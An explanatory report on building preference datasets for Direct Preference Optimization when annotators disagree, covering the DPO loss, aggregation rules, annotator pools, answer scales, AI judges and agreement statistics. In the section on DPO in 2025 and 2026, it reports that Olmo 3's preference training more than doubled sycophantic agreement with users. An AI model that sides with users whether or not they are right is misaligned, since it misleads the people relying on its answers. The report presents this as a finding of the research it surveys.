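# Building preference datasets for Direct Preference Optimization when human judges disagree

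## What a preference dataset contains and how Direct Preference Optimization uses it

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on a preference dataset, which is a collection of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two candidate responses, one marked as preferred. People called annotators compare the responses and choose the one they prefer. DPO makes the model more likely to write the preferred response and less likely to write the other.

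Annotators who judge the same pair of responses often disagree, but only one response can be marked as preferred. Building the dataset therefore requires an aggregation rule, which is any procedure that turns several judgments of a pair into what the training data records. The resulting single verdict is called the consensus label. How much the choice of rule matters depends on what the record can hold and how the training formula uses it.

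### The record and its place in training

The record is short. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used open-source training library, contains this example:

| prompt | chosen | rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is | blue. | green. |

The "chosen" field holds the response that won the comparison, and the "rejected" field holds the one that lost. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide, *Direct preference optimization*, uses the same three items under the names prompt, preferred output and non-preferred output. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) represents the record as a triplet $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of prompt, winning response and losing response. Real records are much longer than the one about the sky. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) contains 40,476 human-judged pairs, in which responses average 1,695 characters and the conversations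 leading up to them average 2,638.

Developers usually train a language model on preference pairs after two earlier stages. They first train it to predict text on a very large corpus (pre-training), and then on example prompts with good answers, so that it learns to respond to instructions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the paper that introduced the method, explains the need for preference training with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. Pre-training supplies the knowledge, and a later stage has to train the model to choose among the things it could say. Comparisons are useful for this because people often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an expert answer themselves.

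### What came before DPO

An earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used the pairs indirectly. Developers first trained a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, to give chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones. The reward model was often a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer. The language model then wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for text similar to its training data.

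DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It keeps the preference pairs, the penalty for drifting from the reference model and the statistical assumption behind the reward model, but reduces training to classifying which of two responses was chosen. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on controlling sentiment, summarizing forum posts and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it as good as PPO or better. Those models are small by 2026 standards, but DPO avoids the reward model and reinforcement learning at any size.

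A developer with a reward model can check how well it predicts new human judgments before using it to train the language model. DPO trains the language model directly on the labels, so the developer can't use this check to catch a bad rule for combining judges' conflicting labels.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Both procedures rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people choose. Every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

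$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. That probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and it is 0.5 when the scores are equal.

This assumption allows for disagreement. If two responses' scores differ by 0.4, about 60 percent of judgments will favour the one with the higher score, as though all annotators were reading the same scale with some error. But because each response has only one score, the model cannot represent two groups of annotators with opposite tastes. It treats their disagreement as noise around a shared opinion.

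### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues began with the goal that RLHF already had: find the model that earns the highest expected reward, minus $\beta$ times its distance from a reference model. That problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to response $y$, $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the best model, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Solving for the reward gives

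$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it is the same for both responses of a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a comparison that the language model's own probabilities can supply, hence the paper's subtitle, which calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

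Now replace the ideal model $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the change in the logarithm of a response's probability from the reference model to the trained one. The difference between the two scores then becomes the margin,

$$z = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

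and the loss for one pair, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(z),$$

averaged over the dataset. In words, the margin measures how much more the trained model has raised the chosen response than the rejected one, relative to the reference model, times $\beta$. The reference is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. Where the pairs came from some other model that is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference. The positive number $\beta$ is the developer's to set, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the reference.

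Before the first training step, the model and the reference are identical, so for any pair $\Delta$ is 0 for both responses and the margin $z$ is 0. The model's implied preference for the chosen response is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training later brings the margin to 2, the implied preference rises to $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ and the loss falls to 0.127.

| Margin $z$ | Implied preference $\sigma(z)$ | Loss | Gradient weight $\sigma(-z)$ |
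|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The change needed for a margin of 2 depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must rise by a factor of $e^4$, about 55. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original paper, the factor is $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million. That factor applies to whole responses, so over 400 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) it is a shift of only about 5 percent per token.

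The last column of the table comes from the gradient, the direction and size of each adjustment to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the weight $\sigma(-z)$ shrinks as the model's margin in favor of the chosen response grows. (The paper's appendix reverses the two terms inside $\sigma$; the version in its main text is correct.) Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could wreck the model, and their samples show summaries that end up repeating the word "when". The weight never reaches zero, so whenever one response is labeled the winner, a larger margin means a smaller loss.

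### Where the votes disappear

Suppose five annotators judge two pairs of responses. All five prefer the same response in the first pair, but the vote split on the second is 3 to 2. Majority rule gives each pair a consensus label, and each pair becomes a record with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The standard record has no field for the vote split.

The DPO loss has no input for how the judges' votes split. The code in Rafailov and colleagues' paper takes the log-probabilities of the responses under the trained and reference models, two lists identifying the winning and losing response in each pair, and $\beta$. At a margin of 0, a pair with a 5–0 vote and a pair with a 3–2 vote both have a loss of 0.693 and a gradient weight of 0.5. At a margin of 2, both have a loss of 0.127 and a gradient weight of 0.12. Changing the vote on a given pair from 5–0 to 3–2 therefore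 leaves its gradient the same. At a margin of 2, the model's implied preference is 0.88, which is below the 100 percent agreement on the first pair but well above the 60 percent on the second, and training keeps pushing both upward.

This departs from the theory that justifies the loss, which assumes that the comparisons are drawn at random from people's preferences. In such a dataset, a response that 60 percent of people prefer would be the loser in some records, and a consensus label removes those records. The developer could restore them by writing one record per vote, or could replace the hard label, which names one winner, with a soft label, which gives the probability that each response is preferred. The response that the trained model favours then depends on a voting rule implicit in the loss. The report covers soft labels and this voting rule later.

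In their survey, Liu and colleagues write that the usual practice assumes annotators have uniform preferences, and warn that this skews models towards the majority and can treat under-represented groups unfairly. A record with three fields also leaves out the annotators' reasons. Wang and colleagues, for example, had three to five people judge each pair and asked each for a justification of one or two sentences. The following sections discuss how to handle the disagreement and the reasons, before or during training.

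### DPO in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use DPO routinely, but at different stages of training. Some train with SFT and DPO alone, and others put DPO between SFT and a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models in which an online form of DPO comes last, after reinforcement learning, to improve conversation. The model writes fresh responses, and a reward model, which ordinary DPO does not need, scores them to supply the preference labels.

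In the most recent example, *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) trained a family of Japanese models with SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from their own SFT model and had OpenAI's openly licensed model gpt-oss-120b score each one for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. They kept a pair only if the best score was above 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2, with looser limits for safety prompts, and dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. That left 154,561 pairs for training the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger, both with $\beta = 0.5$.

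There is only one judge here, so votes can't split, but information still goes missing in the same way. A pair with scores of 7 and 5 and a pair with scores of 10 and 1 both pass the filter, and the loss treats them alike.

Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish its training data, was trained partly on preference pairs labeled without comparing the two responses. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 pairs treat a response from a 32-billion-parameter model as chosen and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more cover conversations of several turns. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, attributes the gains from DPO to high contrast between the two responses, and found that the pairs labeled by source model and the pairs judged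 by GPT improved different things.

However, the labels had a side effect. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user whether or not the user is right) more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed elevated through reinforcement learning. Training on the heuristic pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the judged pairs alone. Labeling pairs by a rule, without annotators checking the results, can apparently teach a model unintended preferences.

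Models have supplied preference labels since the first DPO experiments, in one of which Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to label pairs of film-review continuations. The Arabic-centred models of *Jais 2* (2026) used over 200,000 pairs, with a frontier language model as judge in at least part of the process. Some pairs are still made by hand. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the instruction-following pairs by hand for a small model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, and used an in-house reward model to score the writing pairs.

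In Li and colleagues' own test of about 300 prompts, DPO improved writing and open-ended answers, helped a little with following instructions, and left knowledge and reasoning roughly unchanged. The test was small, but its results agree with OpenAI's guide, which recommends DPO for focusing summaries on the right things and for tone and style. (OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027.) So DPO helps most where quality is a matter of judgment, which is also where annotators have the most room to differ.

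### Why human judgments still matter

In mathematics or programming, a developer can check an answer by rule and reward the model accordingly. Wang and colleagues contrast this with writing an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot all matter and no program can verify any of them. A judge model can still score the story, but the score is a prediction of what readers would prefer, which can only be checked against readers' own judgments.

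Judges also have biases. GPT-4, the judge for several datasets from 2023, tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. If gpt-oss-120b has the same bias, some candidates in LLM-jp-4's comparisons may have won partly because they resembled its writing, since it also wrote most of the reasoning and answers used to train the SFT model. The Japanese team ruled out GPT, Claude and Llama models as judges because of their terms of use.

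The case for using human judges has weak points. Wang and colleagues cite GPT-4's 86.0 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a test of agreement with reference preferences. But they consider that benchmark outdated, partly because GPT-4 supplied some of the reference answers, and model judges have improved since. They also note that early human datasets, made by crowd workers or volunteers with little quality control, were so poor that GPT-4's labels were an improvement. Their remaining evidence, that leading AI companies were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025, is indirect, and the team was presenting its own human-annotated dataset. Even so, the vote split from three to five people per pair gives a dataset builder a measure of how contested the pair is, which a single score from a single judge cannot provide.

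## Collecting the judgments: prompts, response pairs, annotators and scales

How annotators split over a pair of responses depends on the responses themselves, who the annotators are, what instructions they received and which answers the form allowed. The developer decides all of this before anyone votes, and no aggregation rule can recover an answer that the form did not allow.

The makers of early datasets took less care over these choices. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, released in April 2022, was one of the first general-purpose preference datasets, and Wang and colleagues criticize it for using simple prompts and weak models. They used much stricter procedures to build HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in March 2025.

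Crowdworkers and experts judged the same response pairs for MultiPref, a 2024 dataset that Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues describe in *ResponseRank* (2025). For PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked people born in 75 countries to talk to language models about subjects they chose and rate the answers (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024).

| | HelpSteer3-Preference | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
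| Size | 40,476 pairs | 10,461 pairs | 8,011 conversations |
| Models that wrote responses | 17 | 6 | 21 |
| Annotators | over 6,400 | 227 | 1,500 |
| Annotators per item | 3 to 5 | 4 (2 of them experts) | 1 |
| Answer | −3 to 3, without 0 | five points, including a tie | hidden 1–100 score for each response |
| Reasons | written justification | ratings on three criteria | written feedback and ratings of attributes |

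### Choosing the prompts

Wang and colleagues took their prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The Code and Multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023. The General and STEM prompts came from WildChat-1M, a newer set of a million conversations. They sampled ShareGPT by language and WildChat by topic and complexity. General prompts make up 46 percent of the finished dataset, Code 22 percent, Multilingual 20 percent and STEM 12 percent.

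Annotators then removed more prompts by flagging them instead of rating them. Reasons for flagging included requests for medical, legal or financial advice, requests for unsafe content (even for use in a novel) and questions that needed knowledge of events after July 2024. These rules make sense for a dataset intended for commercial use, but they also remove many of the prompts on which people disagree most about how cautious an assistant should be.

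Kirk and colleagues wanted those prompts, so they asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything at all, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something controversial in the participant's own community or country. Abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up significantly more often in the controversial conversations, and recipes and travel in the unguided ones. Two datasets may therefore differ in their rates of disagreement only because their prompts differ.

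### Generating the two responses

Wang and colleagues generated two responses to every prompt, each with a different model. They used 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and whose terms permitted commercial use, ranging from 2 billion to 340 billion parameters. Many prompts were follow-up questions in a longer conversation. For these, the team also replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from the 17 models, to keep ChatGPT's writing out of the dataset. As a result, a user's follow-up can refer to something that the new reply doesn't contain. The team read about a hundred such conversations before annotation began and judged the problem rare.

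Responses from two different models usually differ enough for annotators to choose between them. In PRISM, up to four different models answered a participant's opening prompt, and the model with the highest rating then supplied two responses at each later turn. Kirk and colleagues found that two responses from the same model were more alike in style and content and received closer scores. A developer who samples both responses from one model, as the LLM-jp-4 team did, should therefore expect more near-ties. The advantage of doing so is that, when that model is also the DPO reference, its responses are ones that the trained model is likely to write.

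Differences in length between responses can also decide the vote. Kirk and colleagues instructed every model to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to keep length from driving the ratings. Wang and colleagues set no such limit, and their responses are far longer.

### Recruiting the annotators

Scale AI recruited and managed the HelpSteer3-Preference annotators for the General, STEM and Code prompts, and Translated did so for the Multilingual prompts. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, Code annotators needed software engineering experience, and Multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. Annotators could use a search engine to check facts but could not use a language model, and both vendors took measures to enforce that ban. The HelpSteer project had required annotators to pass a training course and trial assignments since its first dataset in 2023, and it added manual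 reviews to its automated checks.

The annotators came from 77 countries and regions, but the group that judged any one pair was less varied. About 57 percent of annotators for the General prompts were in the United States and 17 percent in the United Kingdom. For Code, the largest groups were in the United States (25 percent), India (20 percent) and Egypt (15 percent). Comparing disagreement on General prompts with disagreement on Code prompts therefore also means comparing two different populations of annotators.

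Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. In the United Kingdom and the United States, they set quotas by age, gender and ethnicity to match a sample of 300 people to each country's census. They ran 33 separate country studies elsewhere so that Europeans and North Americans would not dominate the sample. The participants are still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English. The two census samples were also somewhat skewed, which the team could only partly correct.

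### Who is in the pool, and how to reweight it

To see how much the pool of annotators matters, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting small groups choose a model. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a census-matched sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and checked how the whole sample had rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that served the population worse. In the American sample, groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to make slightly better choices for the population on average, but that average hides the fact that non-white participants were worse off with those choices.

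The experiment was about choosing among finished models, while a preference dataset involves many thousands of smaller choices. But the same mechanism applies, because each consensus label is also a decision a few people make for everyone who will use the model.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a position paper on variation in human labels, recommend treating the collection of preferences like a survey. The developer defines the target population, recruits to quotas, and corrects any remaining imbalance afterwards with poststratification weights. The weight of an annotator in group $g$ is

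$$w_g = \frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the population}}{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the pool}}.$$

Suppose that 100 people compare two responses, that 80 of them are under 45 and 20 are older, and that the target population is half and half. Of the younger annotators 56 prefer response A (70 percent), and of the older ones only 4 do (20 percent). A simple count gives A 60 votes out of 100, so A becomes the chosen response. Each younger annotator should have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, however, and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted support for A is then

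$$\frac{56 \times 0.625 + 4 \times 2.5}{80 \times 0.625 + 20 \times 2.5} = \frac{35 + 10}{100} = 45\%,$$

and the label flips to B.

Reweighting makes the result depend heavily on 20 people. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 100 weighted votes carry about as much information as 64 unweighted ones. Reweighting also can't represent a group with nobody in the pool. With three to five annotators per pair, most groups will be missing from any given pair, so a developer would have to estimate group preferences across many similar pairs. Reweighting to a population makes sense only where the population's taste is the right standard. For judging whether a piece of code runs, a few engineers are a better guide than a census sample.

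### Writing the guidelines

Following long instructions, annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference first rated each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They then compared the two responses, and the comparison had to agree with the helpfulness ratings. "Much better", for example, required a gap of at least two points. If helpfulness did not settle the comparison, annotators considered correctness and then clarity. They could consider length and complexity only when the responses were tied on everything else.

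In one example from the guidelines, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, and the other gets both right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first because the user wanted the winner, even though it has two errors and the other has one. Without such a rule, one annotator might count errors while another judged how serious they were, and their votes would differ more because of their methods than because of the answers.

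Instructions like these reduce disagreement, but they also affect what the labels mean. Wang and colleagues told Code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the Code pairs scored 54.8 percent on the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick the correct answer from two. Guessing would score about 50 percent. The team suspects that the instructions explain the low score, since JudgeBench measures only correctness, and suggests combining the Code pairs with other data that focuses on correctness.

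Annotators were told to slightly prefer the shorter response when they considered two responses tied. Yet the reward model trained on the English-language pairs preferred a correct response to an incorrect one 84.6 percent of the time when both were concise, and only 59.8 percent of the time when the incorrect one was longer. The instruction did not apply to the much larger number of pairs that annotators did not consider tied.

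Kirk and colleagues wrote no guidelines about what makes a response good, because they wanted to record how people's own standards differ. That suits a study of disagreement, but a developer can't easily tell a difference in values from a careless click. Strict guidelines make the votes easier to combine, partly by replacing annotators' standards with the developer's.

### Choosing the answer scale

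A choice between A and B records the direction of a preference but not its strength. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, which doesn't show which preference is stronger. HelpSteer3-Preference therefore uses six ratings, from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with "better" and "slightly better" between them. The scale has no 0, so an annotator who sees no difference must still pick a side, unless both responses are so bad that "neither response is valid" applies.

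MultiPref let annotators mark a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that they also marked whether the preferred response was significantly or only slightly better. Kaufmann and colleagues put the share of ties at 26 percent. The DPO record has no place for a tie, so dataset builders usually leave these judgments out.

Forced choice avoids that loss but produces labels even where annotators have no preference. If $n$ annotators guess, the chance of a unanimous vote is $2^{1-n}$, which is 25 percent for three annotators, 12.5 percent for four and about 6 percent for five. HelpSteer3's rule about the shorter response makes guessing less likely, but indifferent annotators then all vote for the shorter response, and their agreement looks like a shared preference. When many pairs are close, a tie option records the judgments more accurately. Forced choice with a strength scale is a reasonable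 compromise, provided that the developer keeps the strengths and treats "slightly better" as weak evidence.

Preference strength is hard to compare between groups of annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the overall scores in the General, STEM and Code parts form two peaks, near −2 and 2, but those in the Multilingual part form one peak near 0. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give firm verdicts, while Translated's annotators, who judged the Multilingual part, hedged more. Alternatively, the Multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the models' responses differed less. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, whose users were writing to weaker models in early 2023 and may have kept their requests simple.

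The data can't separate the two explanations, because no pair went to both vendors. But the Code prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their scores have two peaks like those of the other Scale AI parts. This somewhat favours the vendor explanation, although code may simply be harder than the average multilingual request. A developer who uses two vendors could test this by sending the same few hundred pairs to both. The cause matters to anyone who filters by strength. Keeping only pairs with a score of at least 2 in either direction would discard a larger share of the Multilingual pairs, perhaps only because of how one company trains its staff.

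### Comparing two responses or rating each one

Developers can also ask annotators to score each response separately and derive the preference from the scores. HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's earlier dataset, used a scale from 1 to 5. Kirk and colleagues used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100, which they hid from participants so that earlier numbers would not anchor later ones. They note that ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. They also acknowledge that rating is more demanding and that one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's.

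In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested the common belief that comparisons give more reliable data than ratings by having the same people judge the same material both ways. They used 720 response pairs from HH-RLHF, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 graduate students in computer science. After an hour of training, the students rated each response from 1 to 5 in one task. In the other, they chose A, B or neither and marked how much better the winner was. The two tasks took place at different times, with the items reshuffled, and two students judged each item. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

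| Agreement between two annotators | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Same answer, or at least one chose neither | 86% | 81% |
| Kappa for A, B or neither | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Kappa for the full scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The differences are small and go in both directions, so Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous than ratings.

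The study also compared each student's direct choice with the choice implied by that student's ratings. The two were an exact match only 60 percent of the time, about as often as different students agreed when using the same format. The pairs that caused strong disagreement overlapped by only about 25 percent between the two tasks, and pooling both sets of answers did not settle the disputed pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things.

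That may be right, but the students did not repeat either task in the same format, so ordinary inconsistency over time could account for part of the gap. The study is also small, with older responses and loose instructions. Even so, the vote split from a single round of annotation is less fixed than it seems, and a developer who switches formats halfway through a project can't count on the labels matching. Xu and colleagues favour collecting several types of feedback, partly because comparisons tend to reward assertive answers. Wang and colleagues asked for both ratings and a preference but required the two to agree, so the ratings can't serve as an independent check.

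### Setting the number of annotators per pair

With a fixed number of judgments, collecting more per pair means covering fewer pairs. MultiPref collected four judgments on each of 10,461 pairs, when the same 41,844 judgments could have covered 41,844 pairs once each. Four judgments per pair make disagreement visible but allow a 2–2 split. An odd number prevents even splits if every annotator must choose a response, but not if annotators can call a tie.

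Spreading the work across more annotators limits the influence of a few people's quirks, but it leaves less evidence about how reliable each person is. The 227 MultiPref annotators gave about 184 judgments each on average. The HelpSteer3-Preference pairs required between 121,000 and 202,000 judgments from more than 6,400 people, or about 19 to 32 each, not counting pairs the team discarded. Even MultiPref has few annotators with enough judgments to study individually. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which analyses them one by one, needed at least 60 judgments per person for its main test, and only 80 people qualified.

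PRISM has one annotator per conversation, so it contains no vote splits. It can still show that people disagree, because several participants asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, and Kirk and colleagues found that their preferences among the answers differed.

### Recording reasons, identities and individual votes

Wang and colleagues searched the justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference for keywords and found words about correctness in 49 percent of them, coherence in 50 percent and verbosity in 31 percent. For STEM prompts, the correctness share was 62 percent. The keyword lists were short, so these figures are undercounts. Still, annotators gave weight to quite different qualities.

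The form limited what annotators could write. The guidelines prescribed the opening of each justification ("@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2") and ruled out first-person statements such as "I think that". An annotator who chose by taste had to express that choice as a fact about the response. PRISM participants instead wrote freely about what was good, bad or missing in each conversation, using 29 words on average. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes how MultiPref annotators rated helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately from their overall preference. Such ratings are easy to count but can capture only the reasons the designers thought of in advance.

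Developers should also store each vote with a pseudonym for the annotator. From separate votes they can calculate what fraction of annotators preferred each response, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* does after leaving out ties. Stable pseudonyms also let them estimate who is careless, reweight the pool, or find groups whose tastes differ. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* uses MultiPref's annotator identities to compare each annotator's ratings on the three criteria with the average ratings of the other three people who judged the pair. PRISM links each score to a survey that includes the participant's description of how an AI should behave, and *PRISM-X* (2026) uses these profiles to personalise models. None of this is possible with only a consensus label, because the votes cannot be reconstructed from it.

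Response times are also worth keeping. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, but some people are quicker than others, so times are comparable mainly within one person's work. Kaufmann and colleagues built a training method that ranks comparisons by preference strength within groups whose times are comparable. On synthetic data with simulated response times, it matched a standard Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83 percent as much data.

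*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows how missing records of this kind limit later analysis. Jha wanted to compare different groups of annotators on the same items but could use only two of four datasets, PRISM and HelpSteer2 being the exceptions. Jha attributes both failures to discarded identities, which is not quite right for PRISM, because it publishes participants' pseudonyms but no two of them rated the same item. HelpSteer2 was unusable, Jha writes, because NVIDIA had released combined scores without annotator identities. Xu and colleagues report that a later update added the individual annotations. This kind of analysis requires both overlapping judgments and stable annotator identities, and a developer has to plan for both at the start.

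Publishing annotators' profiles can compromise their privacy, especially when the profiles cover religion or politics. Kirk and colleagues used pseudonyms, checked the conversations for personal details and barred data users from identifying participants. According to a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, which Xu and colleagues cite, developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whose preferences a commercial model learned.

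### Using AI models as judges

An AI judge saves most of the time and money needed to collect judgments from people. Jha had three open-weight models, two from Qwen and one from Google, judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs twice each, which took between 49 and 122 minutes per model on a single workstation. PRISM took a month to collect, and paying 1,500 people £9 an hour for 70 minutes comes to about £15,750 before platform fees. A developer using an AI judge also doesn't need to recruit annotators and can label new pairs the day they are generated.

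The savings come with different errors from the ones people make. When Jha swapped the order of the two responses, the three judges reversed their verdicts on 45, 25 and 24 percent of pairs. Human annotators as a group showed almost no such bias in HelpSteer3-Preference, where the average score was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. A developer can run every comparison in both orders and drop the pairs whose verdict changes, but with the least stable of Jha's judges this would remove nearly half of the dataset.

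The answer format also affected the verdicts. Jha had one judge evaluate the same 500 pairs twice, answering once in a small block of structured text and once with a bare symbol, and the verdicts matched only 47 percent of the time. Of the verdicts that switched from one response to the other, 146 went from A to B and 3 from B to A. Collecting more verdicts in the same format would not average out such a one-sided bias.

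The judges also agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers more often than with its experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, possibly because the models learned from crowdworkers' preferences. Jha could not test this explanation, and an earlier run with one judge and half the sample was inconclusive. The models had 26 to 35 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier. Separately, some judges prefer their own writing, as GPT-4 did, and swapping the order of the responses does not fix this.

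Several AI judges do not replace several people either. Dsouza and Kovatchev also labeled their 720 pairs with models of up to 8 billion parameters, by checking which response each model gave the higher probability. The models agreed strongly with one another, with a kappa above 0.8 in all but one comparison, but they agreed with the students less than the students agreed among themselves. Larger models agreed with people more, so these results probably understate what current judges can do. Disagreement between models of this size did not predict which response pairs people would dispute. The pairs on which two models disagreed sharply had an overlap below 7 percent with those that had divided the students.

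## Measuring disagreement and finding its causes

When several people have judged each pair, a developer can measure how often they disagree, but the right aggregation rule depends on why they disagree. A majority vote corrects mistakes when some annotators misread the responses, but it discards the minority's preferences when annotators want different things from an assistant. Agreement statistics can't distinguish these cases.

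### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of response pairs on which two annotators give the same answer. With more than two annotators, the developer averages over every pair of annotators. Five annotators form ten pairs, and in a 4–1 vote six of those pairs agree, so agreement is 60 percent. A 3–2 vote has 40 percent agreement.

Two people who toss coins will still agree on about half of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

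$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose that two annotators judge 100 pairs and agree on 70, and that each chooses response A half the time. By chance, both would choose A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of the pairs and both would choose B on another 25 percent, so $p_e = 0.5$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.7 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.4.$$

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that the chance term uses each annotator's own frequencies. If both annotators chose A on 80 percent of pairs, chance would give 0.64 + 0.04 = 68 percent agreement, and the same 70 agreements would produce a kappa of only 0.06. Developers can mostly avoid this problem in comparisons by randomizing which response appears as A, but it may remain in ratings. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reported a kappa of 0.43 for coherence after all quality control, against 0.79 for helpfulness. The responses averaged 3.64 out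 of 4 for coherence, and when nearly every response gets a high rating, annotators have little room to agree more often than chance predicts.

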